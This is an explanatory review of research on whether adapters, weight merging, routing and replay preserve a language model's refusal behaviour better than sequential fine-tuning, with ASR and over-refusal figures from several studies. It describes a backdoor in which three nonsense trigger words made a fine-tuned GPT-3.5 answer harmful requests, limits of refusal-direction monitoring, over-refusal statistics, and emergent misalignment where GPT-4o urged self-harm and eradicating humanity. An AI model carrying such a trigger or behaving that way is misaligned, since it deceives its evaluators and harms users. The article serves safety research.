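# Whether adapters, merging and routing keep a model's alignment better than sequential fine-tuning

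## Four ways to add a skill, and how a loss of safety is measured

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It is trained in stages, first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and usually also to refuse harmful requests. The last stage produces the model's safety behaviour, which in most research on the subject means refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Anyone who later wants to teach the model something new will normally fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This is a problem because fine-tuning works on the same weights that hold the safety behaviour.

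A developer might have a safe general model and want it to be good at medicine, law and code as well. The training examples may come from different teams at different times, and the medical ones may be confidential. There are broadly four ways to add these skills, and they differ first in which parts of the original model they leave unchanged.

In sequential fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on one task after another, such as medicine, then law, then code, starting each time from the weights the last task left. With full fine-tuning, every weight may change each time, so the original model survives only as a backup copy without the new skills. During the training on code, nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, unless the developer uses replay, which mixes in stored examples of safe behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language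 Models Compromises Safety*, showed that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusal. After a single pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat gave maximally harmful answers to 16.1% of harmful requests, up from 0.3%.

With isolated adapters, the developer freezes the original model, trains a small set of additional weights for medicine, and stores them in a separate file. Law and code each get their own file, trained on the same frozen original, so work on the legal adapter doesn't change the medical one. Switching off every adapter restores the original model exactly. When an adapter is on, the original behavior is not guaranteed, because the added weights alter the computation for harmful requests as well as for medical questions.

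Merging combines separately trained models, one per skill, by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) describe the appeal of getting a single model that needs no more computing resources to run than any one of the originals. The original model files stay unchanged, but no training run produced the merged model's weights, so nobody knows how it behaves until somebody tests it.

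Routing keeps adapters and experts separate and chooses which one to use for each prompt or each token (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). An expert is a model, an adapter or a block of layers trained for one skill and meant to be combined with others. The simplest router picks one adapter for each prompt. More elaborate versions are harder to distinguish from merging. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), presents a mechanism that selects the parts of the task updates relevant to each input, as an alternative to one fixed merge. Routing leaves the original model and the experts unchanged, but it adds a router that can make mistakes. For example, the router may send a harmful request phrased as a medical question to a medical expert that refuses less readily than the original model would.

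### Small adapters and isolated adapters

Most adapters in this field are LoRA adapters, short for low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. For a given matrix W, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with

W + BA

while W stays frozen and training adjusts only B and A. Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, a common size in a model of 7 billion parameters. It then holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and the two together hold 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 in W. B starts out as all zeros, so that training begins from exactly the original behaviour.

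For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes at rank 4. Storing a hundred adapted versions then takes about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

A small adapter can still have a large effect. The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, and every entry can be nonzero. A rank of 16 prevents the entries from varying independently, but it does not confine the change to a small part of the model.

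Nor does small mean isolated. Smallness concerns how many numbers the developer trains, isolation what the developer trains them on and where they end up. Hu and colleagues point out that one can add BA into W and store the sum, which saves computing time when the model runs, and that one can subtract BA again to recover W. So far the developer has lost nothing. Isolation ends when the developer treats the sum as the new starting point and trains the next adapter on it. After medicine, law and code the matrix is then

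W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃

and training fitted the legal adapter B₂A₂ to a model that already contained the medical one. Subtracting B₁A₁ at that stage does not restore any model that ever existed, and leaves the legal adapter running on weights for which nobody trained it. A folded-in adapter of this kind is just as small as an isolated one. In every respect that matters for safety it is a form of sequential fine-tuning.

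In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) show how much damage a small update can do. They used LoRA at rank 8 throughout, so adapter size cannot explain the differences between their results. They first taught LLaMA2-7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones that sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, after which it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets. The figure was 46.4% when they used Python programming data instead, and 6.2% with sentences from film reviews. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning, so it leaves open whether a small update does less harm than a large one.

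### Merging as arithmetic

The basic quantity in merging is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it:

τ = θ(after) − θ(before)

For a matrix with an isolated LoRA adapter, the task vector τ is BA. Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, adding half of τ gives a weaker version of the same change, and subtracting τ changes the model in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues showed that a task vector can encode a behaviour close to safety, much as it encodes a skill. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency.

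The arithmetic makes sense only among models that began from the same checkpoint. Two networks trained from scratch may compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them number by number would mix parts that have nothing to do with each other. Song and Zheng also give a bound on the damage. Write "loss" for the error that training tries to reduce, and K for a constant that limits how sharply the loss curves. For two models θ₁ and θ₂,

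loss(average) ≤ ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] + (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually stay close together, which keeps the last term small. This is reassuring for a skill both models have, but much less so for safety. If the loss measures failure to refuse, and θ₁ refuses well while θ₂ has stopped refusing, the bound guarantees only that the merged model's loss will not be much higher than the midpoint of the two models' losses.

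The practical problem is interference, the loss that occurs when updates for different skills change the same weights in conflicting ways. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two causes. A weight may matter a lot to one skill and hardly at all to the others, so averaging shrinks the change that skill needs. Or the updates for two skills may change the same weight in opposite directions. The paper reports these sign conflicts even between two models, and more of them with each model added.

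Researchers have proposed many merging rules, of which five recur in the experiments on safety:

- Simple averaging takes the mean of the models' weights, which amounts to adding the mean of their task vectors to the original.
- Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a factor λ, which the developer normally tunes on held-out data. With N models and λ = 1/N it is the same as averaging.
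- TIES first trims each task vector to its largest values, by default the top 20%. For each weight it then elects the sign with the greater total behind it and averages only the values that have that sign, ignoring zeros.
- DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, is a preparatory step for use with another rule. It sets a random share p of each task vector to zero and multiplies what remains by 1/(1 − p).
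- MagMax, from Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues (2024), in *MagMax*, fine-tunes on the tasks one after another and computes a task vector after each. For every weight it keeps the single value of largest magnitude, whatever its sign.

An example with three weights shows how differently these rules affect the safety update. Suppose safety training changes the weights by (4, 0, −3), maths training by (−1, 3, 2) and code training by (−2, 1, 2).

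| Rule | Merged update | Effect on the safety update |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) | First entry nearly gone, third has changed sign |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | (0.4, 1.6, 0.4) | Almost the same |
| TIES without trimming | (4, 2, 2) | First entry intact, third reversed |
| MagMax selection, λ = 1 | (4, 3, −3) | Both entries intact |

Averaging nearly erases the safety update, because the maths and code updates oppose it at both weights it changes. TIES keeps the sign with the larger total at each weight. On the first weight, the positive total is 4 and the negative total is 3, so the safety update's 4 is kept in full. On the third, the maths and code updates total 4 against the safety update's 3, so the safety update is dropped. MagMax keeps the largest change at each weight, regardless of sign.

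DARE has no row in the table because its result is random. With p at one half, the safety update could become (8, 0, 0), (0, 0, −6), (8, 0, −6) or (0, 0, 0). The mean of these outcomes is still (4, 0, −3), so DARE followed by averaging gives, in expectation, the same result as averaging alone. It therefore does not remove a systematic conflict between safety and skill. Yu and colleagues found that randomly dropping 90% of an update can cause no significant drop in performance, which suggests that the updates are highly redundant.

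The MagMax row applies the selection rule to three independently trained updates, a variant that Marczak and colleagues call MaxAbs. MagMax itself uses models trained in sequence, so the second task vector already contains the first. If successive updates simply added up, the task vectors would be (4, 0, −3), (3, 3, −1) and (1, 4, 1), and the rule would select (4, 4, −3). Plain sequential fine-tuning would end at the last of the three, (1, 4, 1). This is only a sketch, because real updates depend on where training starts, but Marczak and colleagues did find fewer sign conflicts among models trained in sequence than among those trained independently. On their image-recognition benchmarks, MagMax averaged 74.5% accuracy and MaxAbs 71.2%.

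MagMax selects values by size, so it favours safety in the table only because the safety update happens to have the largest ones. If the safety update were (1.6, 0, −1.2), with maths and code unchanged, MagMax would give (−2, 3, 2) and TIES would give (−1.5, 2, 2), and neither result would retain any of the safety update. *Tunable MAGMAX* (2026) points out that, in general, the rule does not account for how important each task is to the user. A developer who cares more about refusal than about code has to adjust for that separately, for instance by scaling up the safety update before merging.

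When Alssum and colleagues applied MagMax to a language model they had fine-tuned on mathematics, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 66.0% to 16.0%, and its mathematics score fell by two percentage points. Three methods that used stored safety examples during training each brought compliance below 1%.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Figures like these are attack success rates. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, and lower is better. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used test with 510 harmful behaviours, write it as

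ASR = (1/N) Σ c(answerᵢ, behaviour)

where N is the number of test prompts and the classifier c, usually another language model, returns 1 if the answer carries out the harmful behaviour and 0 if it does not. The name comes from security testing, where somebody tries to trick the model with a cleverly built prompt. In studies of fine-tuning the "attack" is often no more than the plain request.

The ASR is simple to calculate, but it depends on how the test is set up and scored. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers alone could shift it by up to 30% under the scoring methods then in use, which looked for set phrases in the text. They called comparisons between papers on that basis "effectively meaningless". Better classifiers and a fixed answer length have reduced the problem, but others remain. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that evaluators specify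 whether success means any answer other than a refusal, a breach of policy, useful help towards the harmful goal, or a completed task. Evaluators should also state whether they count answers or requests. For example, if each answer has an independent 10% chance of being harmful and the tester tries every request ten times, about 10% of the answers will be harmful, but about 65% of the requests will produce at least one harmful answer.

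For this reason, the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured on Llama-2 can't be compared directly with the 66.0% that Alssum and colleagues report in *Unforgotten Safety*, although both figures are for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models after harmless fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues started from Meta's own safety-trained version and counted only answers that GPT-4 gave the worst of five grades. Alssum and colleagues did the safety training themselves and used different data, test prompts and judge model. Comparisons within one study that change only the training method are far more trustworthy.

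A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so ASR has to be read alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Lower is again better. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as questions about how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model fully refused only 0.8%, but it also complied with more of the unsafe prompts in the contrast set than any other model tested. Over-refusal is therefore also insufficient by itself, because a model that answers everything scores zero.

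Both numbers are needed because methods that score similarly on one can differ widely on the other. In a harder version of their experiment, Alssum and colleagues replaced a tenth of the mathematics data with harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model had an ASR of 76.7% and refused only 1.3% of safe prompts. Lisa, a defence that uses extra safety data during fine-tuning, cut the ASR to 1.8% but raised refusals of safe prompts to 18.0%. Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the model's internal state close to that of the safety-trained version, achieved a much better balance, with an ASR of 2.7% and refusals of 3.0%. However, its ASR rose to 55.6% when the researchers doubled the share of harmful examples.

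A model that does well on both counts has still passed only a test of refusal, which is one part of alignment. An aligned model is usually described, including by Qi and colleagues, as helpful, truthful and harmless, and ASR measures only part of harmlessness. It does not measure whether the medical model invents a dosage or the legal model tells clients what they want to hear, and it can miss emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that sometimes follows training on narrow harmful data. Most experiments on added skills have nevertheless measured safety by refusal, and have used open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer.

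Whether a model refuses can depend on wording that the safety test doesn't include. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, adding three nonsense words to the end of every request that received a harmful answer. On their ordinary benchmark, the fine-tuned model gave maximally harmful answers to 4.2% of requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. It did so for 63.3% of requests when the three words were added.

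## Three skills learned one after another

Adding three skills one after another takes at least three rounds of fine-tuning, so the effect of a single round is only part of the problem. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) taught two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three harmless tasks in turn and measured their refusals after each one. The tasks were generating code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions, with 5,000 training examples each. For each task, they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter and folded it into the weights before starting the next, so the procedure counts as sequential fine-tuning.

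The researchers trained the model on the three tasks in all six possible orders. After each task, they sent it 240 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving out the copyright cases. The table gives the ASR in per cent after the first, second and third task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B (52.1 at the start) | Llama-3-8B (5.8 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
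| Science, summaries, code | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |
| Mean | 64.3 → 70.8 → 68.7 | 23.2 → 29.7 → 33.5 |

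Every sequence ended with a higher ASR than the original model had, although none of the tasks was harmful. On average, it rose 16.6 points to 68.7% on Mistral and 27.7 points to 33.5% on Llama.

The order of the tasks strongly affected the final ASR, which ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama. On both models, the two sequences that ended with science questions had the highest final ASR. On Llama, these sequences averaged 47.7%, yet science questions raised the ASR only to 10.4% when they came first, the smallest rise of the three tasks. Code, whenever it came last, lowered the ASR that the two earlier tasks had left behind, though never to the original level. Nobody has yet explained this pattern. Chance is an unlikely cause, because repeating the first sequence in the table with three random seeds changed the final ASR by only a few points.

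Sequential fine-tuning can do more damage than a single round even when every round teaches the same task. In a side experiment, the researchers split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them in three rounds, which raised the ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. A single round on 5,000 code examples had raised it by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. Splitting the training therefore more than doubled the increase on Mistral and made no clear difference on Llama.

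After fine-tuning on the three tasks, the model was more willing to answer everything, including harmful requests. OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, has a hard set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The original Llama refused 72.4% of a sample of 500, and the fine-tuned model refused 12.3% on average. A developer who tested only ordinary use might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

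### What isolated adapters would have changed

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test isolated adapters, but their table allows an estimate. The first adapter in each sequence was trained on the original model, before any adapter had been folded into it, so the ASR after the first task is also the ASR of that task's adapter used alone. The estimates that follow are inferences from their figures, not results they report.

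On Llama, the three isolated adapters would have had an ASR of 30.4% (code), 28.7% (summaries) and 10.4% (science questions). Their mean is 23.2%, compared with 33.5% for the model that learned all three skills in sequence. On Mistral, the two means are 64.3% and 68.7%. Isolation would avoid the damage that accumulates over the sequence, but not the damage a single adapter does while it is switched on, which accounts for about 63% of the average rise in ASR on Llama and 73% on Mistral.

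The averages hide how much the results depend on the skill. On Llama, the isolated adapter for science questions has an ASR of only 10.4%, but the one for code has an ASR of 30.4%, and three of the six sequences ended below that with all three skills in the model. On Mistral, the means differ by only 4.4 points, and each underlying figure has a sampling error of about three points.

Isolation has two advantages that the means don't capture. First, Llama returns to 5.8% with every adapter off, so the average over all users depends on how many requests need an adapter. Second, an isolated adapter's test result doesn't change when the developer adds a fourth skill or trains the skills in another order. In a sequence, the harmless-looking result for science questions would have been a poor predictor of their later effect. The estimate assumes that only one adapter is on at a time. A request to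 summarise German documentation and write code from it might need two, and these figures don't cover how two isolated adapters behave together.

### Replay: supplied answers or stored outputs

The other way to limit the damage is to keep the sequence and add replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built one fixed set of 500 safety examples and mixed it into the 5,000 examples of every task. It had 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests, worded to look suspicious, with helpful answers. Such a set can serve in training in two ways, and the researchers tested them separately. The quantity that training minimises was

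L = CE(task) + β · CE(safety examples) + α · MSE(logits, stored logits)

Cross-entropy (CE) is the usual training error, and it is large when the model gives a low probability to the words of the desired answer. Logits are the raw scores a model computes for every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. The researchers ran the original model on the safety examples beforehand and stored its logits. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between those stored logits and the logits of the model being trained.

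With β = 1 and α = 0, the method is experience replay (ER), which trains the model on the supplied refusals and helpful answers. With β = 0 and α = 1, it is dark experience replay (DER), which trains the model to match whatever scores the original model gave. DER++ uses both terms, and plain fine-tuning uses neither. The figures below are percentages averaged over the first three orders in the earlier table, so those for plain fine-tuning differ slightly from the ones above.

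| Model and method | ASR, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama, plain | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama, ER | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama, DER | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama, DER++ | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral, plain | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral, ER | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
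| Mistral, DER | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral, DER++ | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |

ER nearly eliminated compliance with these requests on both models, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests. On Llama, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. With DER, Llama had 4.9% ASR and 4.5% over-refusal, almost exactly where it had started.

On Mistral the same method left the ASR at 46.7%. The DER term is zero when the model's scores have not moved, so at best it keeps the original behaviour, and the original Mistral complied with half of the harmful requests. By contrast, the refusals supplied in ER don't depend on what the original model would have said. DER also preserved over-refusal, with Llama still refusing nearly three quarters of the OR-Bench hard prompts.

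The researchers had filtered the safety examples, keeping only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Mistral's stored scores thus came entirely from cases it had handled well. Matching them still kept the model close to its old behaviour on HarmBench, including its bad answers. This also explains why DER looked better in an earlier test by Alssum and colleagues, who ranked it above every other method they tried after one task, including merging with MagMax. They had given their models safety training just before, so the stored scores came from a safe model.

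DER++ fell between the two on Mistral, and the effects of supplied answers and the DER term were not additive. Supplied answers cut Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points when they were the only addition, but by 39.6 points when the DER term was already there. In two orders on Mistral, reducing the share of harmful requests in the DER++ set from 70% to 50% lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench by 11 and 15 points and raised the ASR by 5.5 and 1.2 points. That trade-off is reasonable for many products, but two runs on one model are too few to settle on a mix.

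None of this was visible in the task scores. Mistral's code score rose from 9.8 before training to between 53.2 and 54.1, whichever method was used. A developer who checked only whether the model had learned the three skills could not have told a model that complied with 70% of harmful requests from one that refused two thirds of difficult harmless ones.

A smaller check on Google's Gemma-2-9B gave the same ranking of ER and DER, but plain fine-tuning did much less damage to this model, raising its ASR from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%. The damage varies with the model, and the study tested no model above 9 billion parameters and no sequence longer than three tasks. Its requests were fixed in advance, so it does not show whether replay would still work against someone who rewords requests to get past a refusal.

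A developer could combine replay with isolation by mixing the same 500 examples into the training of each isolated adapter, which would address the damage that isolation leaves. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not report that combination separately.

### The refusal direction as a warning sign

Testing a model on hundreds of requests after every task takes effort, and it would be convenient to read the loss of safety off the model's internal state. Arditi and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that this might be possible. They found in 13 open models that refusal depended largely on a single direction in the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. To find the direction, one averages the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts and takes the difference:

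r = mean(activations on harmful prompts) − mean(activations on harmless prompts)

Preserving r, the direction associated with refusal, did not ensure that Mistral kept refusing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed r after each task and compared it with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. DER preserved r almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.976, but had an ASR of 46.7%. ER and plain fine-tuning rotated r by about the same amount, to similarities of 0.718 and 0.737, yet ER had the best ASR in the comparison, at 1.0%, and plain fine-tuning had the worst, at 69.6%.

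The researchers also deleted the direction from the activations and counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 harmful prompts. On Llama, 71% disappeared after DER and 6% after ER, so the refusals that ER had taught barely depended on the direction the researchers found. They looked at one layer per model, and another layer or several directions together might account for the rest. The result is still discouraging for monitoring, because a change in r shows that training has altered the model but not whether it refuses more or less.

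### Keeping tasks apart does not protect safety by itself

Researchers on continual learning, the study of how models learn tasks in sequence, have long tried to stop new tasks from overwriting old ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed a method for LoRA called O-LoRA. It freezes the adapters of earlier tasks and adds a penalty to the training of the new one. In the notation W + BA, with Bᵢ from an earlier task and Bₜ from the current one, the penalty is

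λ · Σ ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖², summed over all earlier tasks i

O-LoRA's penalty is zero when every column of the new matrix is at right angles to every column of the old ones, so the new task changes a layer's output in directions that the old tasks did not. This works well for learning skills. On a standard set of text-classification tasks, O-LoRA reached an average accuracy of 75.8% after the last task, compared with 43.7% for a single adapter trained on one task after another.

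The sum includes only earlier adapters. The original safety training is in W and has no adapter, so the penalty doesn't protect it. For the first task the sum is empty, so O-LoRA is identical to ordinary LoRA. If medicine comes first, the medical adapter can change what refusal depends on, and O-LoRA then protects that adapter during later tasks.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, compared O-LoRA with a method that gives safety the protection O-LoRA gives only to tasks. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code, with 5,000 examples per subject and five random seeds. Their safety score averages three percentages: refusals on 200 HarmBench prompts, truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and freedom from social bias on the BBQ benchmark. Higher scores are better, unlike with ASR. The skill score averages the test results for the three subjects.

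| Method | Safety score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain sequential LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety data in every task | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor has three steps. First, before each new task, it looks for the directions in the adapter's weights that most affect safe behaviour. The researchers take 500 prompts with correct responses, which are either refusals or helpful answers. For each one, they compute the gradient g, which describes how a small change to each adapter weight would alter the probability of that response. They average the products ggᵀ into a matrix, the empirical Fisher information, and keep the directions that account for 90% of its variation. In a typical layer, the adapter has 131,072 weights, and about eight directions were enough.

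During training on the new task, SafeAnchor then removes from each update the part that lies along those directions. If Π is the projection onto them, the update uses

g − (1 − a) · Πg

where g is now the gradient of the task. With a = 0 the removal is complete. The method chooses a separately for each layer and relaxes the restriction where safety depends less on the layer. An additional term in the loss penalises changes to the model's output on the safety prompts, much as DER does, except that the comparison is with the model before the current task and not with the original. Small changes can therefore still add up from task to task.

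After training on each task, the developer tests the model on 200 held-out harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5% of its starting value, the developer trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and task data. Across the five runs, 3 of the 15 tasks required this extra training.

Guo and colleagues added these parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. Finding the directions without using them left the safety score almost unchanged, at 44.2. Complete removal raised it to 79.6 but lowered skill by 4.4 points. Relaxing the removal by layer raised safety to 82.4 and recovered more than half of the lost skill. The output penalty and the test with repair added the last 2.8 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from protecting safety directly, which O-LoRA does not do.

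In these experiments, plain sequential LoRA lowered the safety score from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code, so each step did more damage than the one before. By the same inference as above, an isolated medical adapter would have kept the score at 78.3. About 27% of the total loss came from that first task, whereas on the models of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado a single task accounted for well over half, so isolation would have helped far more here. However, the paper gives no first-task scores for law and code, and the safety measure is different. Order also mattered much less here, with plain LoRA ending between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders.

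The absolute scores should be read with caution. Guo and colleagues give Mistral-7B-Instruct a starting score of 88.7, which requires a refusal rate of at least 66% even with perfect marks for truthfulness and bias. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that their version of Mistral complied with 52.1% of harmful requests, which puts refusals at 48% or less. A different version of the model, different prompts or a different judge could explain the gap. Results also differ on mixing in safety data. At about 9% of the training examples, it brought the ASR close to 1% under ER, while at 10% it left SafeAnchor's composite score at 64.8. The researchers used different safety examples, and the composite covers more than refusal. None of SafeAnchor's benchmarks measures over-refusal, where ER did badly, so it is unknown whether SafeAnchor avoids that problem.

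O-LoRA did much better in another experiment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in sequence. O-LoRA cut the ASR on HarmBench from 27.8% to 10.0%. On two Qwen models, it cut the average ASR on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, from 36.7% to 16.5% and from 16.6% to 6.8%. Llama and one Qwen model also did better on the tasks than under plain fine-tuning, so learning less does not explain their lower ASR. The other Qwen model did learn less, losing more than three points of task performance.

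O-LoRA plausibly limits how much damage to safety accumulates across tasks. If the first task has already moved the model along a direction that affects refusal, later tasks cannot easily push it further that way. How much this helps would then depend on how much of the damage comes from the first task. Neither study tested this interpretation. Together, the two results show that O-LoRA can reduce the loss of safety even though it wasn't designed to, but that a developer cannot count on it.

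Bach and colleagues also proposed their own remedy, which needs no safety examples. They measured how strongly each training example would change the model and trained only on the fifth of the examples closest to the middle of that range. On Llama, the ASR fell to 5.0%. Some of this drop came from training on less data, since a randomly chosen fifth gave 17.2%. The examples with the strongest effect mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens in the set they inspected, so the format of harmless data can apparently make a model less safe, as can its content.

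### Projecting the adapter after training

SafeAnchor restricts an adapter during training. It would be cheaper to repair one that already exists, and Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a way that needs neither further training nor safety data. It uses two published versions of a model, the aligned chat model and the base model from which the developer made it. For each weight matrix one computes

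V = W(aligned) − W(base)  and  C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V. If BA is the adapter's update for that matrix, CBA is approximately the part of it that lies in the directions alignment training used. When BA and CBA have a cosine similarity below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces BA with CBA. Otherwise it leaves the update alone. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues obtained a harmfulness score of 1.055 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the best possible.

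Safe LoRA did less well on sequences. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their saved adapters with τ = 0.5. On Llama, the mean ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, still far above the original 5.8%, while refusals on the OR-Bench hard set rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the ASR rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. With τ = 1.0, the ASR of one Mistral sequence fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, about where the model had started. The researchers did not measure how much of the three skills remained after projection. They also did not test the method at its best, because they projected the adapters only after all the training was over, and each later adapter had learned on top of unprojected ones.

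Guo and colleagues got better safety scores when they projected after every task: 61.3 instead of 43.6 on Llama-2, and 57.6 instead of 39.2 on Mistral. But this method also had the lowest skill score of any they tried on either model.

The outcome varies just as much after a single round of fine-tuning. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on data of which 5% was unsafe. On Gemma-3-4B, Safe LoRA reduced the ASR from 48.9% to 4.0% without reducing skill. On Llama-3.2-3B it didn't help, and the ASR was 62.1%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary LoRA. Their own method shrinks the parts of the update that lie outside the alignment directions, whereas Safe LoRA removes them. It achieved an ASR of 1.7% on Llama and 1.4% on Gemma. They counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, which is a crude measure but the same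 for all methods.

SaLoRA, which builds a fixed safety module into the adapter before training, has had similar results. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the data was harmful, the ASR with SaLoRA was still 84% on Llama and 88% on a Qwen model. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that SaLoRA helped on Llama but did slightly worse than ordinary LoRA on Gemma.

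All these methods assume that safety has its own directions in the weights, which can be protected without much loss elsewhere. But Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies along those directions, while SafeAnchor removes it. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update along the main directions of alignment training. Deleting these directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as deleting random ones, and it reduced mathematical ability faster than random deletion did. Any training, whether on mathematics or harmful answers, seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

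This is a serious objection to Safe LoRA, which takes its directions from the same difference between aligned and base weights. It applies less directly to SafeAnchor, which finds its directions from the responses to safety prompts and enforces the restriction during training, when the model can still learn the task in another way. But SafeAnchor lost 4.4 points of skill under complete removal, which suggests that its safety directions also partly overlap with those the tasks need.

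## Adapters and full fine-tuning compared on the same data

Even without the restrictions described above, an adapter might be safer than full fine-tuning just because it is small. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained only adapters, so their experiments can't test this. In studies that tried both methods on the same data, the results differed depending on the failure measured. LoRA usually preserves old skills better, but in one careful comparison it was LoRA that produced emergent misalignment.

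### Emergent misalignment after training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads to broad bad behaviour, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then included advice to electrocute oneself and arguments for eradicating humanity. They use the term only if fine-tuning caused the change, both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training subject, and the model has not simply become less capable. By this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice that then gives more of it is not showing emergent misalignment.

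This is a different failure from weakened refusal, and the questions that reveal it are harmless.

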